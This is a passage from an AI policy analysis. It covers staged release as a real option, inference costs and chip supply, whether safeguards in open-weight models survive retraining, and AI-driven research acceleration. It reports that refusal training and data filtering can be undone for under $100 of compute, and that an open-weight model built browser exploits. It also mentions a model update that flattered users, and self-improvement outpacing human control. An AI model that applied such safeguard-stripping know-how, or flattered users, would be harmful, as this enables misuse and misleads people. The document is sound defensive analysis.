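Suppose that full adoption brings 10 per period, and that AI also does 30 of damage per period if it is harmful. These numbers are invented too. A regulator who expected to learn nothing would allow adoption only if the chance of harm were below a third. But if the regulator can withdraw AI later, full adoption in the first period is worth trying at any chance below a half. At 40%, for example, the regulator expects to lose 2 in the first period and gain 6 in the second, because AI will stay in use only if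 it has proved safe. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a formula with a higher cut-off, apparently because of a wrong sign, but the payoffs in the draft give one half.)

If adoption is permanent, the regulator has to weigh what it can learn from adopting AI against the risk of being unable to reverse course if AI proves harmful. With the same numbers, a regulator who puts the chance of harm at 30% would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but should start with about 58% of full adoption when it can learn. One who puts the chance at 35% would keep AI out if there were nothing to learn, but should allow about 46% when it can.

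If researchers can find the harm in a laboratory, there is no need to adopt AI to learn about it. If adoption is also permanent, an optimist has a reason to wait for the results. Gans expects laboratory testing to work best in areas such as medicines and building safety, and less well where AI changes how people behave. A short trial in a school might show that AI discourages students from doing their own work, but miss the later benefits of personal tutoring.

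For open-weight models, the two kinds of learning apply to different dangers. A developer can find out whether a model's safeguards are easy to remove without publishing the weights, by paying experts to attack a private copy. Effects on jobs or public opinion are much harder to discover without real users, but the developer can get those users by offering the model on its own servers, where it can still change or withdraw it. Hosting the model first therefore provides much of the learning that Gans describes without the permanent step of publishing the weights, though it does little for people who need to run the model themselves.

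In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026), who works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners, considers a company that can install AI throughout its business, run a small pilot, or wait. Rapid progress can also be a reason to delay here, because a system installed today may soon be out of date and expensive to upgrade. A pilot is better than waiting only if the lessons are worth more than it costs. Tewari's model leaves out competitors and harm to outsiders, so it is more useful to companies buying AI than to governments deciding on its release.

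### What cannot be undone

The OECD chapter uses climate change to show that both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Governments may not be able to recover money spent on cutting emissions, but they also can't undo the warming that builds up while they wait. AI policy has the same difficulty. The table below is an inference from the arguments so far, and no published study contains it.

| Step | What cannot be undone | What can soften it |
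|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Other people keep their copies | Defenders repair their systems, and newer models overtake the old one |
| Depending on AI | Staff lose skills, and firms scrap older systems | Firms pay to keep a fallback |
| Losing a lead | Rivals set the pace and the terms | The former leader may catch up if progress is slow |
| Delaying benefits | Some patients die before a treatment arrives | Later patients still gain |
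| Creating regulators or new powers | Officials, and firms that profit from the rules, resist repeal | Lawmakers include an expiry date |

Moving too early with AI risks publishing weights and becoming dependent on the technology, while waiting can mean losing a lead and delaying benefits. Acting early against AI risks creating new regulators and powers, which weaken the argument that a government can always lift a ban later. The government may have the legal power to lift it but find that too many people have come to rely on it.

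Calling something irreversible isn't very informative, because any loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way, as Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on how far the effects would fade by themselves and how far people could reverse them if they tried. By that standard, the effects of publishing a weak model's weights may be close to reversible.

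Waiting can also cause a permanent loss without closing off a choice. If a government delays a useful model for a year, some people permanently lose its benefits, but the government can still release it afterwards. In the example above, the 10 lost in the first year is already counted as a drawback of waiting. Waiting closes off choices mainly when someone else acts in the meantime. If a government loses its lead, for example, it may be unable to set safety conditions for the most capable models at all.

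How likely waiting is to close off choices depends partly on AI self-improvement. If bottlenecks limit self-improvement, a country that waits a year may be able to catch up, so its main loss is that the benefits arrive later. If self-improvement compounds, a rival may gain a lead in that year that the country can't close. But compounding also makes published model weights more dangerous, so it increases both the harm from waiting and the harm from releasing too early. Real options analysis can't show which effect is larger without estimates of both.

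### When a staged decision is not an option

Staged release, with a little more access at each step, keeps choices open only if someone would be willing to stop it. Adner and Levinthal (2004) warn in *What Is Not a Real Option* that dividing a commitment into stages doesn't create an option by itself, because the value comes from being able to stop.

A financial option has an expiry date and a market price that shows its current value. A research project usually has neither. When it misses a target, its supporters can always argue that it would succeed with more time, a different method or other customers, and no one can prove them wrong. The careers of the people running the project also depend on it, while senior executives have other projects to think about. At one technology company, managers told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that everyone agreed should end but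 that repeatedly escaped cancellation.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to fix a project's goals, deadlines and limits at the start, but a team that sticks to its original goals may have to abandon something valuable that it found by accident. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004) object in *Real options as engines of choice and heterogeneity* that this definition of a real option is too narrow, and argue that an option has value wherever a firm has future choices and a chance of exclusive access to the results. Adner and Levinthal (2004) reply in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that their critics treat a genuine trade-off as a mere problem of implementation.

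The warning matters for AI because the developer that runs the tests often also wants to release the model. In the invented example, waiting was worth 8.5 only because the developer would keep the weights private if the safeguards failed. If it released the model after a year regardless of the results, waiting would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, which is 10 worse than releasing at once. The opposite mistake, a halt that continues regardless of the results, would be worth 0 because the public would never get the model even if its safeguards turned out to last. To get the 8.5, a developer or government has to decide before the tests begin which results would permit or prevent release, and give someone without a stake in the release the power to enforce that decision.

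## How much will it cost to run the most capable AI?

The price of getting AI to do something it can already do falls quickly every year, and people who call AI cheap usually mean this price. But the cost of getting the best result that any model can produce can rise, because developers keep finding ways for a model to use more computation on a single question. The cost of the best result matters more for the eight cases, because they concern the most capable AI at full strength.

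*The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the cost of running AI models on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. The price of achieving a given score fell roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year for leading models. But developers made much of their progress on advanced benchmarks by using models that cost more to run. The cost of running the most capable AI may therefore rise even as the cost of matching last year's performance falls quickly.

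### Trading training for inference

Ord argued in February 2025 that much of AI's future progress might come from inference compute. News reports at the time suggested that training models much bigger than OpenAI's GPT-4 had brought only modest gains. OpenAI had also announced o1, a "reasoning" model that did better on a hard mathematics test the more computation it used on each problem.

To compare the two kinds of compute, Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

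effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Training compute and extra inference compute can be combined into one total, the amount of pre-training that would give the same performance without the extra inference. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic) is run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four extra orders of magnitude of inference are worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training. The model should then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds up to 10²⁷. Laws that identify powerful models by their training compute could miss this model.

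The 0.7 is near the middle of the range found in earlier research, where ten times as much inference often improved a model as much as about 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Across that range, 10,000 times the inference would make the model perform as if it had been pre-trained with between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

The rule also stops working at some point because, Ord warns, many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference brings no improvement. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. But developers have been pushing the plateau outwards, and OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord's revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), is more cautious. It puts the usual plateau at a few orders of magnitude and adds that the most capable models will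 probably still be those trained with a great deal of compute.

### What the test results show

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked these ideas against public test results. The project was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt based on limits to training compute, but the conclusions are the researcher's own.

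Ruiloba Portilla grouped results on four benchmarks by how many tokens, or pieces of words, each model produced, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. Scores rose with the number of tokens, but by less and less, until they levelled off. The same pattern held among models released in each half-year. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens, so the best results required a lot of both.

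The levelling off is weaker evidence than it looks. No model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink as scores approach that limit. The averages compare different models rather than tracking one model as it gets more time. They also leave out the common method of having a model attempt a problem many times and using a filter to pick the best attempt. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens at which scores peaked grew over time, so it may be higher next year.

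Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much, to get the same score. This almost exactly matches Ord's rule, which gives 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7), but the underlying data imply about 1.2. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, which is 14.4 times the 111,300 needed by models with about ten times as much training. At that rate, inference substitutes for training better than Ord assumed, and 10,000 times the inference would replace almost 3.5 orders of magnitude of training if performance didn't plateau first.

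The rate could shift further because tokens are only a stand-in for compute. Ord explains that under the most standard method, developers who use ten times the training compute make the model about three times as large, so each token takes about three times as much computation. If the models in this comparison followed that pattern, the ones with less training used only four or five times as much inference compute, rather than 14 times. The comparison also uses only one score on one test, which isn't enough evidence to settle the rate.

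The rate also depends on the task. OpenAI released two open-weight models on the same day, and had trained the larger with nine times as much compute. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. On a test of customer-service tasks the smaller model gained more. In general the larger model had the advantage on harder tests, so extra inference seems to be a poor substitute for training where the work is most difficult. (At one point Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite, but the comparison doesn't support it.)

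Extra inference compute can probably make up for one order of magnitude less training compute. Besides the GPQA result, reasoning models have matched, on some benchmarks, ordinary models of similar size that were trained with ten times as much compute. Nobody has shown that inference can make up for the three orders of magnitude in Ord's example, which would require a model whose performance kept improving through four orders of magnitude of extra inference.

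### How fast prices fall

Once an AI achieves a new best result, the cost of matching it soon falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks over time. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question. The average cost decline was 13-fold a year, slower than in this example.

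Other estimates vary enormously.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of a given score for leading models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost of a given score on five benchmarks | 13-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, weighted average without one outlier | Cost of running a combined index of tests | 27-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla, median | Cost of running the same index | 73-fold |
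| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Price per token at a given score on six benchmarks | 9- to 900-fold |

Much of the spread in estimates of how fast prices fall comes from how recently models first reached the score being studied. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when models have just reached it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up. Analysts who study newly reached scores will therefore report a much faster fall than those who study older ones.

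A single expensive model can also distort an average. When Ruiloba Portilla included every level of the index, the weighted average was 32,000-fold a year. Most of that came from one level, which started with o1, a model that had a very high price and used a great many tokens. Without that level, the average was 27-fold a year.

The measured trend in cost also depends on the unit. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, and by December a newer one needed only 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell just 3-fold, according to Epoch AI, so each token had become nearly three times as expensive. Anyone who tracked only the price per token would have concluded that AI was getting more expensive. The trend also varies by subject, and Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics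 but only 7- to 10-fold in puzzles based on games.

All of these estimates mainly measure what customers pay. A company can take a large profit or sell at a loss, so prices may fall faster or more slowly than the cost of the computation. Part of the fall in prices certainly reflects lower computing costs, because chips have improved and developers have learned to get more from each calculation. Developers also train smaller models on more text than would make the most efficient use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute.

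The disagreement matters for policy because the rate at which prices fall determines how long a new capability stays expensive. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI able to reproduce a complicated piece of economic software does the job for $50,000. If the price falls 5-fold a year, the job will cost $1,000 after almost two and a half years. The same drop would take about a year and a half at 13-fold a year, and about 11 months at 73-fold. A government that counted on high costs to limit misuse would have that long to prepare another way to limit it.

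### Will there be enough chips?

Even if each calculation gets cheaper, a shortage of chips could push up the price of the best models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Demand appeared to be growing about 10-fold a year. If that continued, the price of the largest models would rise and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at busy times.

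Long tasks use up capacity especially fast. Epoch AI estimated how much text all of the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate if they ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. They could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request included 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each included 128,000. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, often need to process that much input.

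Estimates of supply have since gone up. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as their raw speed, because a chip running a model spends much of its time moving data. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

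Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many agents the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run. They used forecasts of the supply of high-speed memory, which limits chip production, to estimate the number of chips, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They found that the chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. These are upper limits, since developers also need chips for training and research, and builders may not finish the data centres on time.

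So many chips could produce a glut. If a fifth of this computing power served paying customers at current prices, it would earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. But the leading developers would earn only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if their revenue kept growing fivefold annually. Unless demand grows faster, they will have to cut prices or find other uses for the chips.

Whether there is a shortage or a glut therefore depends mostly on demand, for which the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI's 10-fold figure is based on the number of tokens that Google and other companies process, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those come from large models. Some users' demand is growing much faster. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly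 every month*. But at that rate it would increase 4,000-fold in a year, so the growth can't stay that fast for long.

### What the answer changes

When a company finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run copies of it. Amodei has estimated that this would allow millions of copies. Ord points out that if the model needs 100 times as much inference compute to perform at its best, the company can run only 1% as many copies, or 10,000 instead of a million. The model's effect on the world in the first weeks would then be much smaller. With computing capacity growing 4.6-fold a year, new chips alone would take about three years to make up the difference, though more efficient models would shorten that.

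Heavy inference also affects who can afford to use the most capable AI. The first AI able to do a particular job as well as a person might cost more to run than the person's wages. Researchers could then study it, and officials could see demonstrations, before many employers had a reason to use it. Richer users could also buy better answers. In 2025 OpenAI charged ten times as much for access to the version of its models that used the most inference.

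High running costs limit widespread use of a model more than they limit a single use. Ord roughly estimates that a GPT-4-level model is trained on 10 trillion tokens and produces 1,000 tokens per answer. Its developer would have to produce about 10 billion answers before running the model took more computation than training it, or about 100 million if each answer were 100 times as long. But someone with a single important question could have the model write billions of tokens and still use far less computation than training did.

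Costly inference gives only limited protection against theft and misuse. High running costs may deter a thief who wants to run a rival business with stolen weights. But Ord notes in the revised version of his paper that a thief may need good results on only a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. If extra inference can make weaker models good enough for such tasks, more models become dangerous in this way.

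The same applies to published weights. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a recent test an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It inferred the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. A small criminal group could afford that, so inference was already cheap for this task, whatever it costs to get the best results in mathematics or science.

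People who run a downloaded model themselves lose an economy of scale. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory each time they write a token, and a company can share that work among hundreds of customers. In an idealised calculation by Epoch AI, a rack of 72 chips takes about 0.9 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for one user, and about 1.3 seconds to write 1,000 tokens for each of 870 users at once. A small group asking one question at a time would therefore pay far more per token than a large company, unless it rented access from a business that hosts the model for many people.

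Heavy inference could also make AI harder for governments to monitor. Developers can train a large model most easily at a single site, and such sites are conspicuous enough for Epoch AI to track their construction with satellite images and building permits. Companies can spread inference over many smaller sites, so officials who watch only the largest ones would miss much of what people do with AI. Ord expects monitoring of data centres, checks on cloud customers and export controls on chips all to become less effective. Epoch AI adds that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories' control. However, large training sites are unlikely to disappear if more training keeps improving results at any level of inference, so governments might still be able to tell where developers train the most capable models, but not where people run them.

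Most of these effects depend on developers running the extra inference when customers use the model. They could instead run it during training, by letting a model work on problems at length and then training a new model to reach the same answers directly, which would make the new model both strong and cheap to run.

### Signs of which way the cost is going

The signposts below are inferences from the evidence in this section, and no published study sets them out as a list.

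| What to watch | Points towards cheap inference | Points towards costly inference |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task of the best score on a new, hard test | Stays within a small group's budget | Rises with each new record |
| Time for the price of a new result to fall 50-fold | About a year | Two years or more |
| Scores of one model given more and more inference | Level off early | Keep rising through several orders of magnitude |
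| Access to the largest models | Prices fall and chips stand idle | Prices rise and companies ration use |
| Cost of a finished job with the best open-weight model | A few thousand dollars, even for hard jobs | Affordable only for large organisations |

A fall in the price per token doesn't necessarily mean that the most capable AI is getting cheaper to run, because a model may use many more tokens for each task. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading companies devote to inference, but changes in that amount are also hard to interpret. It could rise because each answer takes more compute or because more people are asking questions.

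The third row is the hardest to fill in with public data. Ruiloba Portilla had too few results to tell whether the plateau is weakening for models with the same amount of training, or whether the exchange rate is changing. Developers could supply this evidence by testing each new model at several levels of inference, until its scores stop improving, and publishing the cost of each level.

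## Can safeguards survive once a model's weights are public?

As open-weight models get cheaper to run, more people can afford to run them, so protection against misuse depends increasingly on safeguards inside the model itself. Users can cheaply remove the safeguards in today's open-weight models. Researchers have had more success leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but in the models tested so far, an attacker with suitable material could add the missing knowledge with less than $100 of computing.

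### Which safeguards remain after release

A developer can screen questions and answers, monitor use and ban customers only while it runs the model itself. It can publish a screening program alongside the weights, but users can switch it off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The developer also loses the power to correct mistakes. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

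Refusal training and "unlearning", which is extra training meant to make a finished model forget a subject, both change the weights, so their effects remain in a downloaded copy. Further training can reverse them. Casper and colleagues find that the inventors of new defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test them, even the best defences last only several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to ordinary work.

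At least one open-weight developer accepts much of this. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, and the safety organisation Concordia AI acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that malicious users can strip out safeguards and that a release can't be reversed. They conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also argue that the largest models take so much computing power and skill to retrain that the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. This is only partly reassuring, since one such group can share its altered copy.

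### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous subject usually still contains knowledge of it. Refusal training affects whether the model uses that knowledge, and further training can reverse the effect. If the model never contained the knowledge, an attacker has to add it, which takes more training than reversing refusals and requires suitable training material.

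In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training data. For the strictest version, the researchers discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8% to 9% of documents, many of them harmless. In another version, a second program checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

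The researchers then tested the models on relatively harmless biology questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On one form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Filtering did not harm their general abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text. That is over ten times as much training as models protected by the best methods applied after training could resist.

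Filtering also held up better when people adapted the model for harmless purposes. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles how an already trained model processes dangerous subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data. It gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

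### What filtering does not prevent

A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents. The researchers note that an attacker who can find the right document may not need the model. That argument works for single facts, but a more capable model could combine many documents, plan the work and correct the attacker's mistakes.

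Filtering also seems to do little about a model's general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained without examples of such behavior were not consistently harder to corrupt. They suspect this is because precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or compliant.

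Filtering is harder still for cyberattack skills, because a model learns them from ordinary code. A developer could discard documents about hacking, but a model good enough at programming to be useful could probably work out much of what was missing. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. So even if filtering produces lasting safeguards against biological misuse, safeguards against cyberattack may remain removable.

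Filtering does not always work in science either. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, and add that companies publish too little about their filters to allow precise comparisons.

### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard at less than $100, if the attacker already has suitable text.

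The main obstacle may be getting that text. The stand-in material and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But nobody knows how good the material has to be, and even $200,000 would be at most a thousandth of the cost of developing a leading model.

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own test on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other tasks. The effect was greater in larger models. Further training restored the lost performance for no more than about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

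In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by training the model against the unwanted subject from the start, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed medical documents from the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they used some of those documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting them. In a model with about 1 billion weights, this raised the amount of medical text needed to undo the safeguard from 100,000 tokens to 2.09 million. The model lost little general ability but got worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

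The table below shows the further training in each of the three studies as a share of the model's original training, calculated from the studies' figures. The researchers used different tests of recovery, so the table does not rank the methods.

| Study | What the researchers did | Weights in the model | Further training, as a share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered out text on biological threats | 6.9 billion | Up to 0.06% |
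| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtered out viral proteins | 3 billion | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered out medical text | 1 billion | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Filtered it out and trained against it | 1 billion | 0.01% |

A fully lasting safeguard would have a share close to 100%. Every safeguard in the table is below 0.5%, so by this standard all of them are removable.

Researchers disagree about whether filtering gets harder to undo as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that larger language models needed proportionally less further training to recover what was filtered out, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. Glarou and Jaggi report that the training needed to undo their method, as a share of the original training, fell from about 0.017% in their smallest model to 0.01% in their largest. The share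 needed to undo filtering alone fell much faster, so their method's advantage over filtering alone rose from 3-fold to 20-fold.

Theory does not guarantee that safeguards will survive either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that training a model without any of the harmful documents leaves it with no information from them, but does not determine how quickly it could learn them later. The researchers also changed how fast a model learned without removing more data or altering its answers. A developer might therefore make a model look resistant in a standard test even though an attacker could still retrain it easily.

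### What developers test before release

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Before publishing the weights of such a model, a developer would need to test what it could do without the safeguards and after harmful retraining.

Few developers publish a worst-case test of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after harmful retraining. None mentioned a staged release or training designed to resist tampering. Some developers may have done such work without reporting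 it, but outsiders cannot judge unreported results.

### How long defenders have to prepare

If safeguards can be removed, attackers can use a dangerous capability without them once an open-weight model has it. The lag between closed and open-weight models therefore determines how long defenders have to prepare. Suppose a closed model released in January can find serious flaws in hospital software. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, attackers could gain the same ability between May and August. Before then, defenders would need to get access to the closed model, find the flaws and write fixes, and hospitals would need to install the fixes.

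*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack ability. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

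AI cyber capability can change a lot in a few months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to a half as long as those the leading models can.

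The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. The closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are only advertised prices, but they suggest that running costs would not give defenders much extra time for cyber tasks of this difficulty.

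AISI warns that the estimate may not hold for the newest capabilities. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability AISI had seen. If the same lag applied to them, open-weight models would have caught up between August and November.

Kimi K3 was still well short of that level. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights later that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on flaws in the software behind the Chrome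 browser, it did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, even though nobody had yet altered the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the outside safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, but an ordinary customer would face those safeguards. The practical difference between open and closed models may therefore be smaller for an attacker than the scores suggest.

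The results probably overstate what Kimi K3 could do against a well-protected company, because the simulated network had deliberate weaknesses and no one defending it, and the model did not have to avoid setting off alarms. The lag is also a rough guide, since AISI based the July figure on only two open-weight models and made little effort to get their best performance. Defenders could have less time to prepare if someone stole a closed model's weights, or more if developers gave them access before release.

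### What would count as a lasting safeguard

Several developments would suggest that safeguards are becoming lasting. These signposts are inferences from the evidence above:

- The cost of undoing a safeguard, as a share of the cost of training the model, rises steeply as models get larger.
- A filtered model remains unable to help with a dangerous task when users give it documents and search tools.
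- Developers publish worst-case tests before release, and outside teams with more money and time fail to do better.
- A safeguard against cyberattack holds without making the model a worse programmer.

Signs that safeguards don't last are easier to spot. If altered copies of a supposedly protected model appear within weeks of its release and can do what the developer tried to prevent, the safeguard was removable. A narrowing lag makes the removal of safeguards more dangerous, but it isn't evidence about whether they last.

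One successful attack shows that a safeguard can be removed, but failed attacks show only that those methods did not work. The strongest evidence that a safeguard will last would therefore come from a large, well-funded attempt to break it. In an invented example, a developer spends $300 million training a model that lacks a dangerous biological capability. Several independent teams get the weights, expert help, their own training material and a year to restore the capability. They test the model on realistic work, because a multiple-choice score may not reflect what an attacker could do. If the cheapest successful attempt costs $200 million, the safeguard is lasting for that capability, at least until someone finds a cheaper method. If it costs $1 million, the safeguard may still stop a small criminal group working alone, but it would not stop a state or criminals who later download the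 state's altered copy.

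## Will AI that does AI research speed up its own progress?

The time defenders have to prepare for each new capability depends on how fast AI research moves, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two opposed views of where this automation will lead. Some observers expect companies to automate AI research completely, after which capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. Others regard AI as one more software tool for researchers. Evidence published in November 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up progress markedly at one leading company. Nobody has shown whether this faster progress will lead to further acceleration.

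### How the loop works

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what could happen once AI does all the research at an AI company. Better software lets the company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. "Software" here covers algorithms, training data and techniques for getting more out of a finished model. Forethought holds the number of chips constant to test whether better software alone could sustain this loop.

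Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. The loop speeds up only if the growing AI workforce more than makes up for this. Economists measure the balance with the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose software has just doubled, so that the company can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, the extra effort brings more than one further doubling and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, it brings less than one and progress slows down. In Forethought's model:

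time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is 1 if adding researchers raises research effort proportionally, and lower if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for chips. With p at 1, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before if r is 1.2, and about 19% more if r is 0.8. The table applies the formula to a first doubling of 12 days, which is roughly the three months Forethought assumes for each recent doubling, sped up eightfold.

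| Doublings of software | Total time if r = 1.2 | Total time if r = 1 | Total time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 days | 60 days | 87 days |
| 10 | 75 days | 120 days | 295 days |
| 20 | 99 days | 240 days | 5.4 years |

The three paths are hard to tell apart at first. After five doublings the fastest is only 39 days ahead of the slowest, but after 20 doublings it is more than five years ahead. If r stayed at 1.2 forever, software would become infinitely good within 110 days. Forethought avoids this result by lowering r as software approaches a limit, which it guesses is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away.

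Even bottlenecked self-improvement could begin with a large jump. With r at 0.8 in this example, software would double 12 times in about 15 months before the doubling time returned to the original three months. At the old pace, those 12 doublings would have taken three years. A government preparing for the bottlenecked cases should therefore allow for a year or so of very rapid change.

### Where the estimates of r come from

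Forethought imagines AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so that research labour grows 900-fold. It estimates that software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The estimate rests partly on a survey of five AI researchers. When asked directly how much such AI would speed up overall progress, they gave answers from 2-fold to 20-fold, averaging 5-fold. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average rose to 14-fold.

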